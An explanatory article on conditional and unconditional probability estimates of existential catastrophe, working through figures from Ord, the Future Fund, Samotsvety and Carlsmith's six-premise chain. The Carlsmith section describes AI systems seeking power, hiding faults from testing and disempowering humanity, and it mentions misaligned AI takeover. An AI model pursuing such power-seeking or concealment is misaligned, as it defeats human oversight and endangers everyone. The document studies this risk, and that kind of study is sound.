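# Conditional and unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe

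## What are conditional and unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with permanently and drastically reduced prospects. None has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the probability of one by counting past cases, and most estimates rely at least partly on judgement. An unconditional estimate is the probability that the catastrophe happens at all, while a conditional estimate is the probability that it happens if a stated condition is true.

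Conditional and unconditional estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other. Compare "AI will destroy humanity's potential this century" with "AI will destroy humanity's potential this century, if anyone builds an AI more intelligent than humanity in that time". Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), puts the probability of the first at about 10% and the second at about 20%. In *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord estimated a chance of about 50% that such an AI arrives this century, and an 80% chance that humanity then stays in charge of its future. That leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe if such an AI arrives, which becomes 10% when multiplied by the 50% chance that it does. Quoting either figure is accurate, but a reader who saw only the numbers might think they came from two people, one twice as worried as the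 other.

### The outcome and its probability

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Both definitions include more than extinction, and Greaves (2023) explains why they should in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the concern is dying out early. Some futures in which people survive are also about as bad as early extinction, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime with permanent control of the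 whole world.

Global catastrophe is a looser term, with no single crisp definition according to ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025). One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. An event could pass either threshold and leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, so a probability of global catastrophe cannot be used as a probability of existential catastrophe. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to when humanity passes the point of no return, even if the deaths come later, so Ord's estimates for "this century" can include a collapse that plays out in the next one.

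*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two accounts of what it means to give an existential catastrophe a probability. On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something has occurred in past observations, which makes good sense for asteroid strikes. On the subjective, or Bayesian, account, it is a person's level of belief, which that person revises as evidence comes in. The subjective account is the natural one for an event that has no precedent and could happen only once. Ord's 10% means that he is about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. Of the 66 sources the paper reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's subjective opinion, including every source on AI.

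Philosophers often measure a degree of belief by asking what bet a person would accept. For a conditional estimate, the bet is cancelled and all stakes are returned if the condition is false. This method works badly for existential catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that a bet cannot elicit a probability for an event that nobody can verify, and after extinction there would be no one to verify the outcome or pay. Bets on catastrophes with survivors are not much easier to settle. Greaves observes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover of the world could not know for certain that it was permanent.

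That leaves two checks on a subjective estimate. The person making it can give reasons, which others can challenge, and that person's various estimates must be consistent with each other. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using such estimates on practical grounds. It argues that risk managers commonly have to get imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when they must make a choice and doing nothing is just one of the options. The consistency check involves conditional probability.

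### The arithmetic

Write C for the catastrophe and E for the condition. The ratio formula defines the conditional probability:

P(C|E) = P(C and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than zero.

The conditional probability of C given E is the share of possible futures containing E that also contain C. With Ord's figures, this is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. For a fixed P(C and E), the conditional probability is higher when E is less likely.

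To get from conditional estimates back to an unconditional one takes the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(C|E)P(E) + P(C|not E)P(not E).

In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance that someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at about human level) by some date. The forecaster's conditional estimates of existential catastrophe by that date are 15% if someone builds AGI and 2% if nobody does, since wars and pandemics could still cause one. The unconditional estimate is then 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.06 + 0.012 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

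The unconditional estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional estimates, so it always falls between them, between 2% and 15% in this case. Its exact position depends on P(E). A conditional estimate can therefore be lower than the unconditional one. This forecaster's estimate drops from 7.2% to 2% on the assumption that nobody builds AGI.

Ord's calculation for AI has only one term because it rests on the assumption that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe unless someone builds an AI more intelligent than humanity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* mentions the possibility that less powerful AI could also pose existential risks. If so, the missing term, for catastrophe without an AI more intelligent than humanity, is above zero. That term is clearly above zero for existential catastrophe from any cause, which Ord puts at one in six for the century.

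Two other quantities are easy to confuse with P(C|E), which is 15% in the invented example. P(C and E), the probability that someone builds AGI and a catastrophe also occurs, is 6%. P(E|C), the probability that someone has built AGI given that a catastrophe has occurred, is 0.06 / 0.072, or about 83%. Ord's real estimates show a similar gap. He puts the risk from AI at one in ten and the risk from all sources at one in six, so AI accounts for roughly 60% of the total. That 60% is the chance that AI would be the source of a catastrophe if one occurred, whereas Ord's probability that building smarter-than-human AI ends in catastrophe is 20%.

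### Aird's database

Michael Aird (2020) compiled a spreadsheet of existential risk estimates by many authors, in connection with the organisation Convergence Analysis. Its main sheet covers existential catastrophe, extinction or similar losses, and Aird tried to keep it mostly to unconditional estimates. Conditional estimates are on a separate sheet. Another sheet lists probabilities of less extreme events, such as the outbreak of a nuclear war.

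For example, Ord's estimates for nuclear war are split across all three sheets. Ord puts the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within a hundred years at about 5%, which is on the sheet for less extreme events. The probability that such a war would end human potential, which Ord puts at about 2%, is on the conditional sheet. The main sheet has only their product, 0.1%.

Aird explains the separation with the same example, saying that an estimate of existential catastrophe as a result of nuclear war belongs on the main sheet, but separate estimates of the war and of its consequences do not. This lets readers compare roughly similar estimates in the main column. Ord puts the risk from climate change at about 0.1%, roughly equal to his estimate for nuclear war. If the main column listed the 2% instead, a reader who missed the condition would think nuclear war was twenty times as dangerous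 as climate change.

It can be hard to sort the estimates into conditional and unconditional ones. The May 2023 version of the front page still includes Aird's warning that it is often hard to be sure what an estimator was estimating, or under what further conditions. For example, Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 paper on nuclear winter, put the chance that one of its smoke scenarios would leave no humans alive at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Aird placed this estimate on the conditional sheet because he thought Oman was taking the smoke as given, but he was not certain.

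Two surveys of AI experts asked similar questions, but their estimates are on different sheets. A 2016 survey asked about the long-run impact of human-level machine intelligence, explicitly assuming that it would exist some day. Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 18%, and this figure is on the conditional sheet. A 2017 survey produced a figure of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run impact from "high-level machine intelligence". That figure is on the main sheet, although it also seems to assume that the machines will exist, since it is hard to see what long-run impact they could have otherwise.

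The conditional sheet was also short, with six entries in May 2020, four on AI and two on nuclear war. Its headings for biological risk, nanotechnology and climate change were empty.

### Four kinds of condition

The condition is usually an enabling event, one that must happen before the catastrophe can occur by a given route, such as someone building AGI or a nuclear war breaking out. The 18% estimate from the 2016 survey is conditional in this way, since respondents assumed the machines would exist.

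An estimate can also be conditional on how people respond to the danger. The condition is usually "business as usual", which means that effort to reduce a risk stays at its present level. Under this condition, Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century rises from one in six to about one in three.

Another condition is that no other disaster happens first. Someone imagining how AI might go wrong in the 2090s will probably picture a civilisation that survived the 2080s intact, so their estimate applies only to futures in which it did. Estimators seldom quantify this. The closest estimate in Aird's database is Ord's guess that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war with each other, which would lower the total from about 17% to 15%.

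Estimators rarely state the remaining condition, which is that the argument behind the estimate is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this is strictly the probability given that the report's argument has no hidden flaw. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The law of total probability, with the soundness of the argument as E, then gives just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues add that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Estimates are therefore unconditional only to a degree. The estimator has tried to average over every premise they could think of, but some possible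 errors are always left out.

### Why people state conditional estimates

Someone deciding how much to worry will usually want P(C), but one reason to publish conditional estimates is that they let researchers divide the work. How wars start and what soot does to harvests are mostly studied by different people, and a conditional estimate lets each group answer the part it knows about. Dave Denkenberger's 2018 model of nuclear war, which Aird describes, took the annual probability of war from earlier work by Barrett and the damage a war would do from a survey that Denkenberger had sent to 31 researchers on global catastrophic risk. Multiplying the two gave a loss of about 0.29% of humanity's far-future potential per year. The inputs were thin, since the survey received only seven replies, one of them Denkenberger's own, but a critic could see both inputs and replace one without changing the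 other. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and arrived at about 0.051%.

Conditional estimates also help to locate a disagreement. Aird lists two figures for the AI researcher Rohin Shah: about 5% that AI causes an existential catastrophe by working against humans, and about 70% for the same outcome given a "discontinuous takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in AI capability. By the law of total probability, the two figures are compatible only if Shah gives the jump a probability of no more than 5/70, or about 7%. A pessimist who is sure that the jump is coming might therefore agree with Shah about what would follow it and disagree only about how likely it is. These figures are rough, because Aird presents them as a reading of informal remarks and Shah was far less certain of the 70% than of the other estimates. Aird also thinks that Shah later raised the 5% to about 9% because of pessimism about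 discontinuous scenarios, which would raise the maximum probability of a jump to about 13%.

Other conditional estimates help with planning. Beard and colleagues note that researchers sometimes estimate the chance of catastrophic climate change separately for different future paths of emissions. A government choosing between those paths needs the separate figures, because a single average over all of them wouldn't help it choose. Similarly, someone planning how to feed people after a nuclear war has to assume that the war has happened, although the probability of war affects how much to spend on preparing.

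## How is a conditional estimate turned into an absolute one?

Turning a conditional estimate into an unconditional one with the law of total probability requires two more numbers: the probability of the condition and the probability of catastrophe if the condition fails. Estimators often publish only some of the numbers needed, and readers fill in the rest. For example, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published a partial set of figures about AGI in September 2022.

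### Filling in the missing year

The fund was offering prizes for analysis that changed its views on AI, so it had to state those views. It thought that if someone developed AGI by 2070, there was a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and, as a result, go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential. It also gave a 20% chance of AGI by 1 January 2043 and a 60% chance by 1 January 2100. The numbers were Nick Beckstead's. He worked at the fund at the time and described them as fair betting odds, with no detailed published model behind them.

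The list has no figure for AGI by 2070, which is the one the multiplication needs. Rose Hadshar wanted it for a comparison with the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In that tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (generalist forecasters selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) estimated catastrophic and extinction risks in 2022. Hadshar drew a straight line between the two dates the fund did give. The start of 2070 comes 27 years into the 57 years from 2043 to 2100, so

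P(AGI by 2070) ≈ 20% + (27/57) × (60% − 20%) ≈ 39%.

Multiplying by the 15% gives about 5.8%.

The straight line is a guess, but probably not a bad one. Beckstead described his curve as roughly a trapezoid, with about twice as much probability per year at the start of the century as at the end. Scaled to a total of 60% by 2100, that trapezoid gives a cumulative probability of about 20% by 2043, as it should, and about 41% by 2070. The product is then 6.2% instead of 5.8%, a small difference for numbers this uncertain.

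Hadshar also converted the fund's prize thresholds. The Future Fund promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of its probabilities to a stated threshold, and the lower thresholds were 7% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070, 10% for AGI by 2043 and 30% for AGI by 2100. The same straight line then gives about 19.5% for AGI by 2070, and 7% of that is about 1.4%. This is the result of moving all three probabilities at once, although moving any one of them was enough to win. An essay that persuaded the fund to lower the 15% to 7%, and left its views on AGI's arrival alone, would have brought the product down only to 2.7%. (FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anyone would be paid.)

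### What the multiplication leaves out

The 5.8% is P(C and E), so it leaves out catastrophes in futures where nobody develops AGI by 2070. The fund gave no probability for those. But P(C|not E) has to be somewhere between 0 and 1, which puts limits on the answer:

P(C|E)P(E) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(C|E)P(E) + 1 − P(E).

The fund's figures give a lower limit of 5.8% and an upper limit of 5.8% + 61%, or about 67%. The upper limit is implausible because it requires catastrophe to be certain if AGI does not arrive by 2070, but the two published numbers are consistent with it. Narrowing the range requires a further judgement, and how much that judgement matters depends on what counts as C.

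Suppose C is a catastrophe from loss of control of AGI at any time in the future. The condition can fail because AGI arrives in 2071, and C could still happen then. The fund's figures imply about a 21% chance that AGI arrives between 2070 and 2100. If the 15% risk applied to those years as well, it would add about 3 percentage points and bring the total to 9%. Arrivals after 2100 would add more. Someone who was sure that AGI would come eventually, and thought the 15% risk held whenever it came, would have an unconditional estimate of 15%.

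If C is existential catastrophe from any cause, the missing term also has to cover dangers other than AI. The fund's contest was not about those dangers, so its figures don't help estimate them.

The term is zero if C is limited to loss of control of AGI by 2070, since nobody can lose control of an AGI that does not exist. It would still be zero if a less capable AI caused the catastrophe, because of how the Future Fund defined the condition. The fund counted AGI as developed if AI systems transformed the world as profoundly as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would, and it ruled that causing extinction or drastically limiting humanity's potential automatically counted as such a transformation. An AI that destroyed humanity in 2060 would therefore have met the condition.

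But the fund's 15% had no deadline for the catastrophe. If someone built AGI in 2069 and humanity lost control of it in 2150, that would count. Hadshar listed the 5.8% beside the year 2070, which is the deadline for AGI, but a reader could easily take it as the deadline for the catastrophe. The 5.8% implies that the risk from loss of control is at most 5.8% by 2070, because it includes later catastrophes, and at least 5.8% over all time, because it leaves out AGI built after 2070.

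### Dates that do not match

The same trouble appears when the catastrophe has a deadline that differs from the condition's. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, asked its panel four supplementary questions while the panel was reviewing a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Three were about whether AGI would exist by the start of 2043, 2070 and 2100. The median answers, as of May 2023, were 12%, 40% and 60%. The fourth was about whether, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will by 2200 have gone extinct or had its future potential drastically curtailed through loss of control of AGI. The median answer was 6%.

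Multiplying 6% by 40% gives 2.4%, the probability that AGI exists by 2070 and that a catastrophe then follows by 2200. This is a lower limit on the risk by 2200, since AGI might first appear in 2080 or 2150 and still cause a catastrophe by then. The upper limit from the formula is 62.4%. Most people would want the risk by 2100, so that they could compare it with other estimates. For that risk, 2.4% is neither a lower nor an upper limit, because it includes catastrophes after 2100 and leaves out any by 2100 that are caused by AGI arriving after 2070.

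There is no standard correction for the extra century. Hadshar reported a survey, conducted after the XPT, that asked 78 superforecasters to assume AGI had arisen by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts who answered the same questions went only from 6% to 7%, perhaps because they expected most of the danger to come soon after AGI arrived. Someone converting the Good Judgment panel's 6% into a figure for 2100 might reasonably divide it by three or leave it almost unchanged, depending on which group they thought the panel resembled.

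The XPT survey's estimates can also be used to work backwards to P(E). The same superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 1% conditional on AGI by 2070. Since P(C) cannot be less than P(C|E)P(E), a person who held both estimates could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%. Good Judgment's panel, also made up of superforecasters, gave 40%. The comparison is rough, because medians do not have to obey the formula as one person's estimates do, but it suggests that using one group's P(E) to convert another group's P(C|E) could nearly double the result.

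### Definitions that do not match

The Good Judgment panel also estimated whether building "APS systems", Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, would become possible and financially feasible by 2070. Its median answer to this question, which Carlsmith had posed, was 80%. The panel's 40% was for the existence of AGI. The two answers can be consistent, because a system might meet Carlsmith's criteria without being able to do nearly every job, and because something can be feasible to build before anyone has built it. It is harder to say whether those differences justify one estimate being twice the other.

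The choice of probability matters a lot for the conversion. The 6% was conditional on AGI, so it should be multiplied by the 40% probability of AGI, which gives 2.4%. Someone who used the 80% instead, reasoning that both probabilities describe advanced AI by 2070, would get 4.8%. Using the 80% correctly would require the panel's estimate of catastrophe by 2200 given APS systems, which nobody asked for. That estimate would probably be below 6%, since the condition includes futures with less capable AI.

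Two estimates that are both conditional on AGI may still have different conditions, because definitions of AGI differ. After FTX collapsed, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest with almost the same question (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It also asked for the probability of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, but it defined AGI as roughly an AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less. This definition required only that AI systems could be trained to do the work, whereas the first contest's required them to bring about a profound transformation. A company could therefore have a system that met the second definition for some years before it transformed anything.

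### Samotsvety's 38%

Some conditional estimates are much higher. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated "the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, conditional on AGI being developed by 2070" at the request of the FTX Foundation, using the Future Fund's definition of AGI. The eleven forecasters' estimates ranged from 4% to 98%. Their organiser, Eli Lifland, combined them into an estimate of 38% by removing the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest.

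Samotsvety's estimate of 38% is about two and a half times the fund's 15%. Part of the difference could come from the wording of the questions, since Samotsvety's covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI and the fund's covered only loss of control. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI it fully controlled would count only under Samotsvety's wording. Lifland thought this difference was not negligible, though he gave most of the weight to takeover by misaligned AI. Neither estimate has a deadline for the catastrophe.

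The forecasters also gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. Drawing a straight line between those figures, as Hadshar did for the fund, gives about 51% for AGI by 2070, and multiplying that by their conditional estimate gives roughly 20%. Five of the eleven had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, the movement from which much of the concern about AI risk comes, before they joined the group. Their combined answers were 23% for the conditional question, 26% for AGI within 20 years and 77% by 2100. The same method gives them about 50% for AGI by 2070, almost the same as the whole group, but a product of under 12%. Their product is lower almost entirely because they thought AGI would be less dangerous than the others did.

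Samotsvety had also given a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, leaving aside futures in which some other catastrophe came first. Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, originally divided this by the 38% and reported that takeover made up about two thirds of the group's AI risk. That ratio meant little, because the 38% was conditional on AGI and the 25% was not. A reader suggested first dividing the 25% by the group's 81% probability of transformative AI by 2100, which gives about a 31% chance of takeover if such AI arrives. That is 82% of the 38%, and the newsletter changed its text to four fifths. The new figure is better but still approximate, because the 31% is conditional on AI arriving by 2100 and the 38% on it arriving by 2070.

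### When the condition becomes likely

All these conversions get easier as the condition becomes more probable. The range between the two limits is exactly 1 − P(E) wide, and the conditional estimate always lies inside it. With the conditional estimate held at 15%, the limits are:

| P(E) | Lower limit on P(C) | Upper limit on P(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 5.8% | 67% |
| 60% | 9% | 49% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
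| 99% | 14.85% | 15.85% |

If someone gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving by 2070, their conditional and unconditional estimates are nearly equal, because the risk without AGI barely affects the total. The two estimates are identical for someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by then.

By late 2026 many forecasters had moved a long way in that direction. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group made a much larger change in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers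 working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of AI having such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

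Other forecasts have longer timelines. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later in November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. The debate's host fell between the two, expecting superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median of 2050 among its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. It used a demanding definition, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises as surpassing the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost.

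Two of these forecasts are themselves conditional. The Institute asked its experts for a year assuming that AGI would come before 2100. An expert who gave that assumption an 80% chance and answered "2050" would be giving AGI by 2050 a 40% chance, not 50%. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. A reader who accepts a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a one in four chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2027, would put the unconditional chance at 37.5%.

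None of the forecasters gave a probability for AGI by 2070 in the sense the fund used. But Erdil, who is on the sceptical side of the debate, has a median thirty years before that deadline. The figure of 39% or 40% dates from 2022 and now looks outdated. It is also reasonable to distrust the forecasters who supplied it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

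### Why a new probability cannot be put into an old product

The obvious update is to keep the old conditional estimate and replace the probability of AGI. With P(E) at 90%, the fund's 15% would give 13.5%, and Samotsvety's 38% would give 34%. This is a mistake unless the danger is the same whenever AGI arrives, because "AGI by 2070" covers everything from 2027 to the end of 2069. The conditional estimate is an average over those arrival dates, weighted by how likely the forecaster thought each was:

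P(C|E) = P(C|early) × P(early|E) + P(C|late) × P(late|E).

When forecasts of AGI move earlier, P(E) goes up and the weights inside P(C|E) also change. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AGI is three times as dangerous if it arrives before 2040 as between 2040 and 2070. Between 2022 and 2026, the forecaster changes only their view of when AGI will arrive.

| Arrival of AGI | Risk if it arrives then | Probability in 2022 | Probability in 2026 |
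|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| 2040 to 2070 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Any time before 2070 | | 40% | 90% |

In 2022, the probability of AGI followed by catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 6%. Dividing this by the 40% probability of AGI gives a conditional estimate of 15%, close to the fund's actual position. In 2026, the probability of both is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 23%, and the conditional estimate rises to about 26%. Multiplying the published 15% by the new 90% probability of AGI would give 13.5%, little more than half the correct 23%.

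The published estimates put much of their probability on AGI arriving late. By Hadshar's interpolation, about half of the fund's probability of AGI by 2070 was for arrival after 2043. Good Judgment's panel gave a 12% chance of AGI by 2043 and 40% by 2070, so its share was 70%. The panel's 6% was therefore mostly an estimate of how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived between 2043 and 2070. It is weak evidence about the risk from AGI in 2028, even for someone who trusts the panel completely.

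Early arrival may be more dangerous. Lifland and colleagues argue that if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, companies are not on track to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They argue that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. More time would allow more alignment research and better security, but would not guarantee either.

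The direction is debatable, however. By the 2060s there might be far more computing hardware for a dangerous system to run on, and many more countries able to build one. If the forecaster in the example had swapped the two risks, assigning 10% to early arrival and 30% to late arrival, the conditional estimate would have fallen from 25% to about 14% between 2022 and 2026. Multiplying the old 25% by the new 90% would then give 22.5% instead of the correct 13%.

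The risk for each arrival period can also change, since four years of work with more capable AI systems are evidence about how hard they are to control. But if forecasters publish a separate risk for each period, readers can at least update the dates without changing the risks. The Future Fund, Samotsvety and Good Judgment published only the average, from which nobody can recover the separate risks.

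## How is a chain of conditional probabilities built?

The Future Fund's 15% is a single number for everything that could happen between the arrival of AGI and the loss of humanity's future, so someone who disagrees with it can't tell which part they disagree with. A chain splits such a number into steps, gives each step its own probability and multiplies them. Ord's estimate for AI has two steps: a 50% chance that someone builds an AI more intelligent than humanity, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The standard example of a longer chain is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report, whose six steps multiply to about 5%.

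### The chain rule

Rearranging the ratio formula gives the probability that two events both happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Repeating the move adds a third event, then a fourth, and so on:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × P(A₃|A₁ and A₂) × … × P(Aₙ|A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule. It does not require the events to be independent, because every factor after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps.

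In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century. If there is a war, the forecaster gives a 50% chance that smoke from burning cities darkens the sky for years. If both happen, the forecaster gives a 60% chance of a worldwide famine. Multiplying the three gives a 1.5% chance that all of these events happen. If the forecaster forgot the conditions at the last step and used 2%, their probability of a worldwide famine this century from any cause, the product would be 0.05%, thirty times too low.

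Each factor must be conditional on all the earlier events, not just the most recent one. The last factor, the probability of famine, is therefore conditional on both the war and the smoke. A huge volcanic eruption could darken the sky too, but it would leave most governments and trade routes working, so famine would be less likely than after a war.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assesses the danger that people will build AI systems that seek power over humans in unintended ways, and then lose control of them. Its argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the premises came true.

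The first premise is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over humans would benefit them. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability of 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, which was informed by research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion. He did not argue for that number in the report, and he encouraged readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

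Carlsmith gave 80% to the second premise, that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. His main reason was that planning and an understanding of the world seem necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. In his sense of the word, there can be an incentive to build something with a feature nobody wants. For example, if the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there is an incentive to make flammable tables. Most of the other 20% covered the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do the work instead.

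The third premise is that it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave this a 40% probability. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system safe in every possible situation, since machine learning selects for behaviour that is measured and developers do not directly control the objectives that result. But the premise covers only the situations a system would actually meet, and developers might manage those by limiting what the system can do, monitoring it and training it against visible power-seeking. He also expected testing to expose many faulty systems before anyone deployed them, unless the systems were good at hiding their faults.

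At the fourth step, deployed systems seek power and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith put this at 65%. The earlier steps already assume strong incentives and faulty systems that look tempting to deploy, so he expected less responsible developers to take the risk and others to feel pressure to follow. But smaller accidents would probably have given some warning, and companies and governments have good reasons to avoid losses of that size.

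Carlsmith gave 40% to the fifth premise, that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and he thought people might still contain the problem. But he also thought that a world in which things had gone this far would be in serious trouble.

The last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it a 95% probability and said he had not thought about it very much. It could be false if, for example, the AI systems in charge went on to create a valuable future.

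| Premise, all by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far | Chance that all six hold, given the premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 24.7% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 38% |
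| 5. It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The product of all six is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. He thought the premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and that two people who disagreed about one of them might be interpreting it differently. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase such as "significant risk" makes it harder for people to find out where they disagree.

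### One chain, many conditional estimates

Each figure in the table's last column is the product of the probabilities that remain once the earlier premises are assumed to hold. If APS systems are feasible by 2070, the remaining five probabilities multiply to 7.9%. If the first four premises hold, the last two multiply to 38% (0.40 × 0.95). The figures range from 7.9% to 100%, although Carlsmith's beliefs are the same in every row.

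The figure someone quotes is likely to depend on what they are writing about. A summary of the report would give the 5%. A comparison with estimates conditional on advanced AI, such as the Future Fund's 15%, would naturally use the 7.9%. Someone writing about how the world should respond to a trillion-dollar AI disaster would want the 38%, because it applies to a world where one has happened. Samotsvety's estimate is also 38%, but it is conditional only on someone developing AGI by 2070, which is a much weaker condition. A reader who saw the two figures without their conditions would think the forecasters agreed.

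The individual steps are even easier to misquote. For example, Carlsmith's 40% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity applies only if the first four premises are true. Without that condition, the chain gives a probability of 5.4%.

Comparing 7.9% with 15% also needs care, because the chain requires both that APS systems become feasible by 2070 and that the catastrophe happen by 2070. If the systems became feasible in 2068, only two years would remain for everything else to go wrong, and a catastrophe in 2075 would not count. The Future Fund's estimate had no deadline for the catastrophe. Carlsmith pointed out that his numbers were for 2070 in particular, and that "later dates, or conditioning on the development of sufficiently advanced systems," would raise them, but he did not say by how much. The table partly shows the effect of conditioning, since assuming feasibility alone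 multiplies the result by about one and a half, but it doesn't cover later dates.

### The same argument in three steps

Carlsmith was aware of the charge that a long chain makes its conclusion look too improbable. As a partial check, he restated the argument with three premises in an appendix:

- APS systems become feasible: 65%.
- Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy: 35%.
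- Deployed unsafe systems disempower humans to an extent that amounts to an existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 4.55%, which also rounds to 5%. The second premise has the same content as the third premise of the long version, where Carlsmith gave it 40%. Its probability is lower here because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith expected that without those incentives, an unsafe system would be less likely to look attractive to deploy.

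Together, the two versions imply a 15% chance of the engineering problem if strong incentives don't exist. The long version gives an 80% chance of strong incentives, and a 40% chance of the problem if they exist. The overall figure is 35%, and by the law of total probability, 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. Carlsmith never stated the 15% figure, but it fits his explanation.

The two products are slightly inconsistent. Any future in which all six premises are true is also one in which all three are true, so the short chain should give at least as high a probability as the long one, but it gives 4.55% against 5.14%. Raising the short chain's last probability from 20% to 23% would remove the conflict, and Carlsmith had already said that small differences were just noise. Still, building two versions of a chain can reveal inconsistencies that one version would not.

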